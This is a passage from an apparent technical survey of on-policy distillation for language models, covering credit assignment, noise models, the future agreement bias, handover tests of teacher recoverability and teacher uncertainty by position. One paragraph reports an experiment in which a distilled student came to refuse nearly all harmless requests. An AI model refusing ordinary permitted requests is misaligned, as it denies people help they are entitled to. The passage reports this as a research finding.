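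Like discounting, subtracting a baseline (a prediction of the later rewards made from the prefix alone) reduces the noise, and it does so without changing the average update. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) proposes such a method for teacher scores, but as a hypothesis to test. The comparison between token-level and sequence-level training therefore partly reflects the sequence-level method's lack of standard improvements.

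Fu and colleagues tested the effect of later rewards in a toy problem. A network with about 4,000 parameters controlled a point on a line, and two teachers trained it on mirror-image tasks, one moving the point from +2 to −3 and the other from −2 to +3. They tried discount factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds each. With a factor of 0, which ignores later rewards, the network consistently learned to move toward both targets. With a factor of 1, which counts later rewards in full, it often drifted away and settled elsewhere. In several runs, the gradient variance at 0.75 or 1 stayed between ten and several thousand times higher than at smaller factors. They treat their variance estimate as a rough indicator because it covers only the network's output layer and comes from eight small groups of rollouts per step.

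### A model in which noise grows with position

The variance bounds treat a reward at position 10 and one at position 10,000 alike. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, add the idea that later rewards are less reliable. They write each reward as an ideal value plus noise,

$$r_k = r_k^* + \sigma_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. As an example, they let the noise grow in proportion to position, $\sigma_k = \delta k$. If the draws at different positions are independent, their variances add up. The expected squared error in the total credit for token $t$ under sequence-level training is then

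$$\delta^2 \sum_{k=t}^{T} k^2.$$

For the first token, the squared error is $\delta^2\,T(T+1)(2T+1)/6$, which grows with the cube of the length. In a rollout of 1,000 tokens, it is about 334 million $\delta^2$. Under token-level training, the first token's credit contains only the noise at its own position, so its squared error is $\delta^2$.

The two methods differ most at the first token. At the last token there are no later rewards to add, so both have a squared error of a million $\delta^2$. Averaged over all 1,000 positions, the squared error is about 750 times larger under sequence-level training. These results depend heavily on the assumption that noise grows with position. If every reward had noise of size $\delta$, the first token's squared error under sequence-level training would be only 1,000 $\delta^2$.

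Independence is a strong assumption. A mistake in the student's reasoning can affect how the teacher scores hundreds of later tokens, so the errors in neighboring scores are probably related. If a single random draw determined the noise at every position, the errors would add up without canceling, and the first token's squared error would be about 250 billion $\delta^2$. If the errors tended to alternate in sign, the squared error could be far below 334 million $\delta^2$.

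The model also assumes that the errors average to zero. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyzes policy gradients with independent, zero-mean reward noise, which raises the variance of the update but does not change its average. Using more rollouts per update would reduce that variance, but it would not help against a teacher that is consistently wrong, such as the one in Fu and colleagues' experiments that gave high probability to the student's repeated text. A teacher with fixed weights also computes the same probabilities each time it processes the same text, so its errors are a fixed function of the prefix rather than noise in the ordinary sense. The normal distribution only represents how those errors vary across prefixes.

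### Navigation with a mismatched teacher

Zhang, Chai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a point that moves in two dimensions for up to 50 steps. They train a teacher to reach one target and a student to reach another, then use on-policy distillation to redirect the student toward the teacher's target. The angle between the targets controls how much the two policies differ at the start, and therefore how far the student's early rollouts stray from the positions covered in the teacher's training.

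| Angle between targets | Token-level training | Sequence-level training |
|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | Reaches the teacher's target | Reaches the teacher's target |
| 60°, 75° and 90° | Reaches the teacher's target | Fails |

The step limit was the same at every angle, so the failures came from the mismatch rather than a longer rollout. Zhang, Chai and colleagues then replaced the trained teacher with a mathematically optimal one, which gives correct guidance everywhere. With this teacher, sequence-level training succeeded even with a very different student, though somewhat more slowly than token-level training. The slower learning fits the variance argument, but outright failure seems to require a teacher that gives wrong guidance in unfamiliar places.

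This usefully separates the two effects, but it does not test the cubic growth in the noise model, which would require rollouts of different lengths. The evidence is also narrow, because both toy experiments used very small networks and three researchers worked on both.

### Sequence-level training can fail without noise

Noise is not the only thing that can make later rewards harmful. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that sequence-level training favors tokens after which the student and teacher already agree, whether or not those tokens are good. They call this the future agreement bias. At any prefix, the exact sequence-level gradient equals a token-level gradient with an altered teacher,

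$$\bar\pi_T(v) \propto \pi_T(v)\,e^{-D_v},$$

where $D_v$ is the reverse KL between student and teacher over everything that may follow token $v$.

Suppose the teacher gives probability 0.9 to token A and 0.1 to token B. After A, the student differs from the teacher by an average of 0.01 per token over the next 500 tokens, so $D_A = 5$. After B, the two models agree completely, so $D_B = 0$. The altered teacher gives A a probability of about 6% and B about 94%. The teacher's preference reverses because a negligible difference at each position adds up over 500 positions.

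Strauss and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a tree in which the student must choose correctly between two branches at each of $L$ levels. The teacher gives the correct branch a much higher probability. But after a wrong first choice, both the teacher and the untrained student give the two branches equal probability at every later level, so they agree perfectly. With sequence-level training, the student adopts the wrong first branch after a single update, and the number of updates needed to solve the task grows at least exponentially in $L^2$. Token-level training needs at most on the order of $L \ln L$ updates. The theorem uses exact gradients, so the result does not depend on sampling noise.

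The gap is this large partly because the teacher in this setup becomes more certain as the tree gets deeper. If the teacher's certainty were fixed, the disagreement after a correct first choice would grow only in proportion to $L$. But the effect also appeared in a transformer trained on a tree with 15 levels and a teacher error rate of one in 10,000 per choice. With sequence-level training, the transformer matched the teacher at the last positions before it corrected the first choice.

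In a more realistic test, Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but the student refused nearly all of them after sequence-level training. Token-level training instead moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions have little room to differ. The same bias could also explain the repetitive or very short outputs that earlier researchers had seen with sequence-level training.

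The bias can also help when a task has several solutions and the student can already carry out one of them in the teacher's way, because sequence-level training may then find that solution sooner. In general, though, the noise and agreement results favor token-level training for long rollouts. Token-level training stops bad later scores from affecting earlier tokens, but it doesn't improve the later scores.

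### When the teacher stops separating tokens

A teacher could become less useful late in a rollout simply by becoming less certain. After an unfamiliar prefix, its distribution may be more diffuse, meaning that it spreads probability over many tokens. In the extreme case, it gives every token in a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$ the same probability, and the reward becomes

$$r_t = -\log|\mathcal V| - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

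The first term is the same whichever token the student chose, so it doesn't affect the average update, for the same reason that earlier rewards don't. The second term depends only on the student. The teacher still scores every token, but its scores no longer indicate which tokens are better.

A natural measure of what the teacher contributes is the variance of its log-probability over the tokens the student might choose,

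$$\Delta_T = \operatorname{Var}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

For a uniform teacher, $\Delta_T$ is exactly zero. To extend the argument to teachers that are merely diffuse, one would like a bound based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy $H$ reaches its maximum of $\log|\mathcal V|$ when the distribution is uniform, which suggests the bound

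$$\Delta_T \le \log^2|\mathcal V| - H(\pi_T)^2.$$

As the teacher approached uniformity, the right-hand side would approach zero and force $\Delta_T$ down with it.

But this bound is false. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the teacher is uniform except for one token, to which it gives a probability of $10^{-12}$. Its entropy is almost at the maximum, and the right-hand side is about 0.0002. If the student samples the exceptional token half the time, the teacher's log-probability is about −27.6 for that token and −11.5 for any other, so the variance is about 65. A very diffuse teacher can therefore still give a very clear signal against a token the student often samples.

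To rule out such cases, a proof of the bound would need to assume that $\log \pi_T(v) \ge -\log|\mathcal V|$ for every token $v$, meaning that the teacher gives each token a probability of at least $1/|\mathcal V|$. Because probabilities add up to 1, only the uniform distribution does this. No milder assumption about entropy can replace this one, because entropy gives almost no weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns near-zero probability, and the student may sample those tokens.

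A weaker claim holds. If the teacher's log-probabilities for the tokens the student might choose all lie within a range of width $w$, then $\Delta_T$ is at most $w^2/4$. For example, a teacher that gives similar probabilities to twenty reasonable ways of continuing a proof will do little to separate them, though it can still penalize nonsense. Greater uncertainty therefore weakens the signal among options to which the teacher gives similar probabilities, but may not weaken the teacher's ability to reject bad ones.

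### A weak preference is not a weak gradient

When the teacher gives every token the same probability, reverse KL pushes the student toward uniformity instead of reinforcing its existing preferences. For example, if the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives each 0.5, the rewards are −0.59 and +1.61, and the average update lowers the probability of the token the student prefers. This push toward uniformity may well damage the student's writing.

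Strauss and colleagues prove exactly when the gradient does vanish. Let $\rho(v) = \log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_\theta(v)$ be the reward that token $v$ would earn at a given prefix, and let $\bar\rho$ be its average under the student. For full-vocabulary scoring, adding up the absolute values of the gradient over all logits at that prefix gives

$$\pi_\theta(y_{<t}\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,|\rho(v)-\bar\rho|\,\big].$$

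The first factor is the probability that the student reaches the prefix. The second measures how much the rewards vary across the tokens the student is likely to choose. When the rewards hardly vary, the gradient is small, even if the two models' predictions differ greatly.

This happens most easily when the student is almost certain. Suppose it gives 0.999 to token A and 0.001 to token B, while the teacher's probabilities are reversed. The student nearly always chooses A and receives a reward of −6.9, but the second factor is only about 0.03. With forward KL, it would be about 2.0, because the gradient is then proportional to the total difference between the two distributions. A large penalty can therefore produce very little learning, at any depth.

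Forward KL is only a partial remedy because it passes on the teacher's preferences more effectively, including any that are wrong because of an unfamiliar prefix. The formula also describes the logits at a single prefix, but in a real model all prefixes share the same weights. When Zhang, Liao and colleagues updated a model on one position at a time, the sampled token's probability almost always changed in the direction of its reward. When they updated on many positions together, the probability changed in that direction only about half the time, because the updates for other positions interfered.

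### Does drift feed itself?

In the most worrying version of the theory, these effects form a loop. Drift here is the distance between the teacher's next-token distribution after the student's prefix and its distribution after a prefix of its own. As drift grows, the teacher becomes less able to distinguish between tokens. With less correction, the student follows its own preferences, which often differ from the teacher's. Each differing token increases the drift, which weakens the next score further. This reasoning also motivates a proposed lookahead reward, which favors tokens that leave the teacher confident about what comes next.

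The loop assumes that the teacher's ability to separate tokens never improves as drift grows. The definitions do not guarantee this, and the example with one nearly impossible token shows that a teacher can strongly reject an option even when it is otherwise uncertain. Whether teachers usually become less confident with depth has to be measured. The loop also assumes that a different token leads to greater drift, which is not always true. A student that writes "so" where the teacher would have written "thus" has hardly changed what should come next, and a student that abandons a bad approach and restates the problem may even reduce the drift.

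The student writes the whole rollout before the teacher scores it, so a weak score at position 5,000 cannot affect the choice at position 5,001 of the same rollout. Within a rollout, drift depends on the student's current weights and on chance. A weak score can increase drift only in later rollouts, through the next update, which may leave a bad behavior uncorrected or damage a good one. Any self-reinforcing loop would therefore run across training steps.

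Zhang, Liao and colleagues found a loop of this kind, with a different cause. In a simulation with a single prefix and a student very unlike its teacher, repeated token-level updates suppressed the student's most likely token, but the probability went to other tokens while that of the teacher's most likely token stayed near zero. Something similar happened when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The two models use different markers to end an answer. Training suppressed the student's marker before the student had learned the teacher's, so its answers grew longer and became repetitive. The teacher also tended to repeat itself when continuing such text, and the two models still agreed closely on the next token.

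This confirms that token-level training can lead a student into text where the teacher's scores are of little use. But the cause here was a mismatch over one token, the end marker, and the problem disappeared when the researchers gave both models the same end marker or left end markers out of the update. They add that a mismatch has this effect only when the teacher puts almost all its probability on a token that the student cannot produce and that the answer needs. The extra length in this case was a result of the failure, so a link between long rollouts and poor scores is not always an effect of length.

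### What is proved and what is assumed

The relation between the two estimators is proved, including the bias of the token-level one. The future agreement bias is also proved, as are the variance bounds when rewards are bounded. A perfectly uniform teacher certainly gives the student no information about which tokens are better. Whether this also holds for a teacher that is only diffuse depends on how it scores the tokens the student actually chooses, and high entropy is not enough to establish it. Self-reinforcing drift depends on both a loss of discrimination and a failure to recover. The growth of noise with position is only a model, and its numbers follow from assumptions that nobody fitted to a real teacher.

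Length matters directly only when the software adds up later rewards. Under token-level training, which most developers use, no result here implies that a score gets worse just because it comes late. Depth can weaken scores there only by making it more likely that the student's prefix contains something the teacher cannot judge well or continue successfully.

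## Handover tests: can a teacher continue from the student's text?

Ross and colleagues' proof for DAgger relied on imaginary runs in which the learner controls the first steps and the expert controls the rest. Researchers can carry out such runs with language models. In a handover test, the student writes an answer, software cuts it at some depth, and the teacher continues from the cut to a final answer, which a checker marks right or wrong. Several continuations from the same cut give an estimate of recoverability, the probability that a model reaches a correct answer from a given prefix:

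$$\Lambda_T(h) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the teacher continues from } h).$$

Here $h$ is the problem plus the student's text so far, $\Lambda_T(h)$ is the probability that the teacher's continuation from $h$ is correct, and $\Lambda_S(h)$ is the same probability for the student. If 12 of 16 teacher continuations are correct, the estimate of $\Lambda_T(h)$ is 0.75. Comparing $\Lambda_T(h)$ with the teacher's accuracy on the problem alone shows how much the student's text lowers the teacher's accuracy, and comparing it with $\Lambda_S(h)$ shows whether a handover still helps.

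Suppose the teacher solves 90% of the problems alone and the student 60%. If the student's text is cut at the very start, the teacher writes everything and accuracy is 90%. Accuracy is 60% with a cut at the very end, however good the teacher is, because the student has already given its answer. Averaged over all of the student's rollouts, the teacher's accuracy must therefore fall to the student's level as the cut moves later. The student's own average stays flat, because a student that continues its own text is generating as usual. The teacher's curve would therefore fall even if the teacher had no defect. The interesting questions are how early it falls and whether a teacher that corrected the student's mistakes would have kept it higher for longer.

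### How early the teacher's lead disappears

In one test, a teacher model lost nearly all of its accuracy lead over a student when it continued from 300 tokens of the student's text. *Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an older model specialized in mathematics, as the student. On the 500 problems of the MATH-500 test, the teacher alone averaged 65.30% over four attempts per problem and the student alone averaged 50.95%. The teacher's accuracy fell to 62.70% when it continued after 100 student tokens and to 51.75% after 300, which erased 18% and 94% of its lead. Full student rollouts in the paper's training runs were much longer, averaging about 1,000 tokens.

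Zhou and colleagues suspect that when the context is unlike anything in its post-training, a model falls back on its pre-training, in which it learned to continue any text plausibly. They did not test this explanation. They also did not separate correct student text from incorrect text, so the student's errors and its unfamiliar style could both have contributed.

Li and colleagues tested handovers much later in the student's text. They took 2,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a mathematics training set, had the student write full rollouts, and kept only the rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens. The student here was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's. When it took over after 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was only 0.02 higher.

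The test does not show how the teacher would do after 16,000 tokens of sound reasoning. A student that solves a problem efficiently stops long before that point, so rollouts of this length probably come mostly from hard problems, failed approaches and loops. Most of the later prefixes therefore probably contained an attempt that was already going wrong. Problem difficulty cannot explain the decline, though, because every cut came from the same rollouts.

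*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student, but with a far larger teacher, the 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. On AIME problems, the teacher's accuracy fell steadily as the student's prefix grew. The teacher stayed more confident about its next token on prefixes it had written itself, which suggests that the student's text, and not position alone, caused the decline. This control measured only confidence, not final accuracy.

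Liu and colleagues repeated the test after training the student with on-policy distillation, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results:

$$C(t) = b + \frac{A}{1+e^{\varepsilon(t-t^*)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the depth in thousands of tokens, $b$ the floor toward which accuracy falls, $A$ the size of the fall, $\varepsilon$ its steepness and $t^*$ its midpoint. Training moved the midpoint from 7,430 tokens to 7,040 and lowered the floor from 0.41 to 0.23. The fitted parameters give these accuracies for the teacher:

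| Student | At the start | After 7,000 tokens | After 14,000 tokens | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| After training | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The fitted curves fall too gradually for the midpoint to be a boundary of useful supervision, which is how the paper describes it. The middle 80% of the fall would take about 20,000 tokens before training and 17,000 after it, so the midpoint's shift of 390 tokens is weak evidence for self-reinforcing drift, though the paper takes it as support.

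The drop in the floor is much more striking, because training was supposed to bring the student closer to the teacher. Drift is one possible reason. Another is that the trained student finished the easier problems sooner, so the deepest prefixes would come from harder problems and worse attempts. Liu and colleagues caution that they compared only two snapshots and did not follow the curve through training.

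Two tests with other Qwen3 models show an effect in the same direction. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) pairs a Qwen3-0.6B student with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the teacher and averages accuracy over 32 samples. When the teacher continued from the student's text, its accuracy dropped quickly toward the student's, which stayed low throughout.

Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, had a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a teacher model, Qwen3-4B, continue from each other's partial solutions on MATH-500. Alone, the student solved 73.8% of the problems and the teacher solved 85.8%. The teacher did worse the more of the student's text it received, and the student did better the more it received of the teacher's. Much of this pattern is guaranteed, because a model that receives a finished solution can only score what the other model scored. Still, the exchange makes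 it less likely that the teacher did worse simply because the text was foreign to it. The teacher's text was just as foreign to the student, yet it helped, so text from another model is not harmful in itself, or at least good content outweighs the harm.

Across these studies, the teacher's lead nearly vanished at lengths ranging from 300 to 16,000 tokens. The models and problems differed too much for a direct comparison, but such a wide range suggests that teachers don't stop being useful at a fixed length. Their usefulness seems to depend more on how much of the solution the student's text has already determined, and whether that part is correct.

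### Correct and incorrect rollouts

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this by separating rollouts with right answers from those with wrong ones. The student was Qwen3-1.7B after 80 steps of on-policy distillation, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The student wrote one rollout for each of 900 problems from DAPO-Math-17K. The researchers excluded rollouts that hit the 16,384-token limit without an answer, and drew 150 correct and 150 incorrect rollouts at random.

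The researchers cut each rollout before the first token and at the seven paragraph breaks nearest to one eighth, two eighths, and so on up to seven eighths of its length. The teacher and the student each wrote 16 continuations from every cut. The researchers also split the incorrect rollouts by whether the teacher succeeded in at least half of its attempts when starting from the problem alone.

| Student's rollout | Number | Teacher's accuracy from the bare problem | Teacher's accuracy from the last cut |
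|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | at least 0.93 | at least 0.93 |
| Incorrect, on a problem the teacher usually solves | 85 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Incorrect, on a problem the teacher seldom solves | 65 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Along the correct rollouts, the teacher's accuracy stayed at or above 0.93 at every cut, so a longer prefix alone did not make the teacher fail. The student's accuracy on these rollouts rose from 0.81 to 0.94. Along the incorrect rollouts on problems the teacher usually solves, the teacher's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.29 and the student's from 0.34 to 0.10.

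The second split separates two problems in the results for incorrect rollouts. On some tasks the student's text misleads a capable teacher, and on others the teacher could hardly have helped in the first place. Pooling the results combines both problems into a single fall from about 0.53 to 0.19.

The researchers repeated the test with a smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, after 40 steps of distillation. On 106 incorrect rollouts from problems the teacher usually solves, the teacher's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.38.

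These prefixes make up much of the training data. In the 1.7B student's incorrect rollouts, 53% of tokens came after a cut from which the teacher succeeded less than 20% of the time, and only 21% came after a cut from which it succeeded at least 80% of the time. Incorrect rollouts held 61% of all training tokens, so for about a third of all tokens (53% of 61%), the student was learning to imitate a teacher that would probably have failed from there. Some of these tokens come from problems that were too hard for the teacher from the start, so better student text would not make the teacher succeed in every case.

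### How well the comparison separates length from error

The comparison between correct and incorrect rollouts is the best evidence in this group that errors matter more than length, but it is imperfect because the researchers sorted the rollouts by how they ended. By the last cut, a correct rollout usually contains most of a working solution, which makes the rest easier. Any harm from length would have to outweigh that help to lower accuracy. The result therefore rules out a large effect of length over this range, but there could still be a small one.

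The cuts also mark fractions of a rollout, not fixed numbers of tokens. Incorrect rollouts with a final answer made up about 39% of the 900, but incorrect rollouts held 61% of the training tokens, so they were probably longer on average. If so, seven eighths of an incorrect rollout is typically a longer prefix than seven eighths of a correct one. A longer prefix leaves the teacher less room, because the prefix and the continuation share a budget of 16,384 tokens. Some failures at late cuts may therefore be continuations that ran out of tokens.

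Problem difficulty is a smaller concern. The problem is the same at every cut in a rollout, so difficulty cannot cause the decline, though it may affect how steep it is. The teacher's initial accuracy was 0.82 on the incorrect rollouts and at least 0.93 on the correct ones, so the incorrect group still contained somewhat harder problems. The 0.82 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 16 continuations to select the problems and to measure initial accuracy, which favors problems on which the teacher got lucky. With 16 attempts per problem, this bias can explain only a small part of the 0.53 drop.

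The same bias may be larger in *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies self-distillation, in which one model plays both roles and the teacher's only advantage is seeing a reference solution. It measures recoverability only on problems that the student got wrong and the teacher got right without a student prefix. This removes problems beyond the teacher's ability, and recoverability still fell as the prefix grew. But each test used a single continuation, built from the most probable tokens, so the teacher's accuracy before any student text was 100% by construction. On a problem that the teacher only just solves, even a harmless change to the prefix could turn a success into a failure.

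The teacher's lead can also shrink for two different reasons. On the 1.7B student's correct rollouts, it shrank from at least 0.12 to at most 0.06 because the student no longer needed help. On the incorrect rollouts from problems the teacher usually solves, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.19 because the teacher could no longer help as much. Li and colleagues report only the lead, so the drop they found, from 0.37 to 0.02, could combine both effects. The second is probably larger, given how they selected the rollouts.

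A cleaner test would have the teacher continue two prefixes of equal length for the same problem, one correct and one with a planted error. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals separated length from error in a similar way, but none of the handover studies did. The handover studies all used mathematics problems, and most used Qwen3 teachers, so their results may not apply to code, essays or agents.

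### Errors that the teacher repeats and can still recognize

When the teacher continues from a student's incorrect text, it evidently takes over some of the student's mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* measures how often the teacher's continuation ended in exactly the student's wrong answer, using 85 incorrect rollouts from problems the teacher usually solves. This happened in 1% of continuations from the bare problem and 35% of those from the last cut, where it accounted for half of all failures.

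Another 36% of continuations from the last cut failed in some other way, compared with 17% at the start. Some of these may also have begun with the student's error and then added a new one. With the 0.6B student, only 15% ended in the student's wrong answer, and about 47% failed in some other way. So copying the student's answer explains only some of the failures, and the share depends on which student wrote the prefix.

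A teacher can adopt the student's error even when it has the solution. Cho and colleagues give an example in Korean in which the student repeatedly wrote that a regular dodecagon has ten sides. The teacher had the English problem and its reference solution in its context. At tokens 36 and 180, the teacher's most probable next token would have corrected the number to twelve. At token 314, after the student had repeated the error, the teacher's most probable token was the student's wrong digit.

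The researchers then checked whether the Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 teacher could recognize errors in the prefixes that misled it. They divided each prefix into numbered paragraphs and, without showing the teacher the reference answer, prompted it to list the mistakes or report none if every step so far was right. A second model, Qwen3-8B, was given the reference answer and judged whether each flagged passage was wrong.

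The share of flags that were valid ranged from 73% to 81% and had little relation to recoverability. It was 73% where the teacher succeeded in fewer than a fifth of its continuations and 74% where it succeeded in at least four fifths. For the smaller student's text, the share ranged from 77% to 84%.

These percentages measure precision, the share of flags that are right, but not recall, the share of errors that the teacher finds. A teacher that flagged one obvious mistake and missed five others would still score well. Precision also becomes easier to achieve as errors accumulate. A flag counted as valid even if the passage only repeated an earlier error or followed from one, and a prefix from which the teacher rarely recovers probably contains many such passages. The teacher could therefore be somewhat worse at detecting errors there and keep the same precision. The judge was also a model,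 and it may disagree with human graders.

Even with these limits, most of the teacher's flags were right on the same prefixes from which it usually failed. The likely reason is how the software presented the text. The handover test placed the student's text inside the teacher's own turn, as though the teacher had written it, and a plausible continuation of a half-finished solution builds on what is already there. The error test presented the same text as someone else's work, with an instruction to look for mistakes, so a plausible continuation was a list of mistakes. This would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in models that answer without reasoning first. However, the researchers ran no test that changed only the presentation, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

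### Why continuing and scoring are different abilities

Recoverability, $\Lambda_T$, equals the accuracy the student would have if it copied the teacher perfectly from a prefix onward. A value of 0.29 is therefore a poor target, though it is still almost three times the student's own 0.10. Recoverability depends on hundreds or thousands of later tokens, whereas the per-token reward concerns only one, so a teacher can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

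Suppose a prefix already contains an error, and each following sentence either builds on the error or goes back to fix it. Suppose also that the teacher goes back with probability 0.05 at each sentence, the student does so with probability 0.01, 40 sentences remain, and going back always leads to the right answer. The teacher then recovers with probability $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%, and the student with probability 33%. But at any one sentence the student nearly always builds on the error, and the reward for doing so is $\log(0.95/0.99)$, about −0.04, which is a very small penalty even though the teacher would usually recover.

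Conversely, some of the teacher's scores can be useful on a hard problem even when recoverability is low. If the problem ends with a calculation that the teacher gets right only one time in ten, recoverability is at most about 0.1, even from a perfect prefix. But the teacher may still give almost no probability to 54 as the answer to seven times eight, and so penalize that error heavily.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* directly tests the teacher's scores just after an error. At 132 cut points, the researchers compared two 64-token continuations, one that carried the error forward and one that corrected it. The correction earned a higher per-token reward by only 0.24 on average, compared with 1.47 when the teacher also had a written critique of the error in its context. The teacher's ordinary scores therefore reflected little of its ability to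 recognize the error.

Part of the 0.24 may come from the student, because a correction that the student would rarely write can earn a higher reward than the error even if the teacher doesn't assign it a higher probability.

Scores can also carry information about a whole rollout that a handover test doesn't measure. Li and colleagues averaged the per-token reward over each rollout. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, a randomly chosen correct rollout had a higher average than a randomly chosen incorrect one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the figure was 75%. Of the two teachers, only JustRL-1.5B improved the student in training, so a teacher whose scores rank finished rollouts fairly well may still give poor guidance on individual tokens.

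## Measurements of the scores themselves

A handover test measures what the teacher would write next, which is only indirect evidence of how well the teacher scores the student's tokens. Studying the scores directly takes less extra computation, because the training software already computes them for every token. Researchers have measured how the scores change along a rollout and whether they are higher when the student's answer is right.

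### Teacher uncertainty by position

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADWIN*, followed a teacher's probabilities along 2,048 student rollouts using two measures. The branching factor at position $t$ is

$$BF_t = \exp\big(H[\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})]\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would make a distribution as uncertain as the teacher's. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each, the branching factor is 2. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the branching factor is 1.06.

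Top-k survival is the share of rollouts in which every token so far was among the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens:

$$S_t^{(k)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{rank}_{i,s} \le k \text{ for all } s \le t\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts and $\text{rank}_{i,s}$ is the teacher's ranking of the token at position $s$ in rollout $i$. Once a rollout has a token outside the top $k$, it no longer counts as surviving, even if all its later tokens are in the top $k$.

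The branching factor rose with position, and survival collapsed quickly. Liang and colleagues conclude that student text drifts into regions the teacher would be unlikely to reach on its own, which gives the teacher a reversed form of exposure bias.

The survival curve is weak evidence for drift, because it would drop toward zero even if the student's tokens were equally likely to fall outside the teacher's top $k$ at every position. If one token in 500 did so, survival would be 37% after 500 tokens and 2% after 2,000. Drift would show up as a rise in that rate at later positions. Text sampled from the teacher would also occasionally include tokens outside the teacher's top $k$, so only a comparison with such text could show how much of the drop comes from the student.

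The branching factor is better evidence because it does not accumulate. Its rise could still partly reflect which rollouts are long enough to reach late positions, since long rollouts probably come from harder problems. But Liu and colleagues found that a teacher stays more confident on prefixes it wrote itself, which suggests that the student's text also contributes to the rise.

Li and colleagues tracked entropy by position during a training run that had a limit of 15,000 tokens and eventually became unstable. Between steps 180 and 250, the teacher's entropy rose first at the end of the rollouts and then at earlier and earlier positions. The student's entropy followed the same pattern. They suggest that unfamiliar prefixes made the teacher's rewards noisier, which then destabilized the student. The student's instability could also have raised the teacher's entropy, because text that is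 becoming incoherent would make almost any model uncertain about the next token.

Fu and colleagues also grouped tokens by position and found that the gaps between the two models' log-probabilities had wider lower tails in several of the later groups, meaning more very large penalties. They interpret this as a noisier teacher signal, but a large penalty may be correct, since a serious mistake should receive one. Other large penalties are unrelated to reasoning. For example, if the two models split the same word into different tokens, the teacher may give the student's first token a very low probability even though the teacher would have written the same word.

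The total disagreement seems to depend much less on position. Liang and colleagues added up the distillation loss from the start of the rollouts to the end and found that it accumulated at a fairly even pace on both math and code. A teacher can therefore become more uncertain later in a rollout without the training loss concentrating in the late tokens.

### Agreement that grows with depth

In other cases, the teacher gives the student's text higher probability as the rollout goes on. The clearest examples are the repetition loops that Fu and colleagues found, in which the teacher gave high probability to each repeated token. They also describe how such behavior developed in one training run. Early on, after the student had effectively reached an answer, the teacher still gave high probability to connecting words such as "implies" and to further checking. Later outputs contained strings of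 "wait" and punctuation. Eventually the student answered an English problem partly in malformed Chinese, and the teacher still gave many of those tokens high probability. Fu and colleagues note that some of this may reflect the teacher's own writing habits.

Liang and colleagues, who found that uncertainty rose on average, also give examples of loops. In one rollout the student repeated meaningless text, and in another it kept trying pairs of integer factors without making progress. The teacher gave positive rewards to a substantial share of the tokens in both.

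Cho and colleagues measured agreement along whole rollouts with a running average of the per-token reward, turned back into a ratio:

$$C_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi_T(y_s)}{\pi_\theta(y_s)}\right).$$

Each probability is conditional on the text before $y_s$. If the teacher gave every student token half the probability the student did, $C_t$ would be 0.5. In Cho and colleagues' self-distillation setup, $C_t$ generally rose toward 1 as the prefix grew. It rose earlier in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Telugu. Because recoverability fell at the same time, they conclude that the teacher had begun to follow the student's mistakes.

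A running average can rise simply because a large early gap is averaged over more tokens. Suppose the first token has a reward of −3 and the two models agree exactly on every later one. $C_t$ still rises from 0.74 after 10 tokens to 0.97 after 100 and 0.997 after 1,000. A rising $C_t$ therefore shows that the later gaps are smaller than the early ones, but not that the teacher's predictions are gradually moving toward the student's.

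Cho and colleagues treat drift as starting once $C_t$ stays above 0.9 for four positions in a row. This happened in 96% to 99% of rollouts, depending on model size, and on average 7% to 10% of the way through. Such a common event is unlikely to be specific to rollouts with mistakes. Once a student has chosen an approach, much of the remaining text may be easy for both models to predict, whether the approach is right or wrong.

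### Uncertainty and agreement are different quantities

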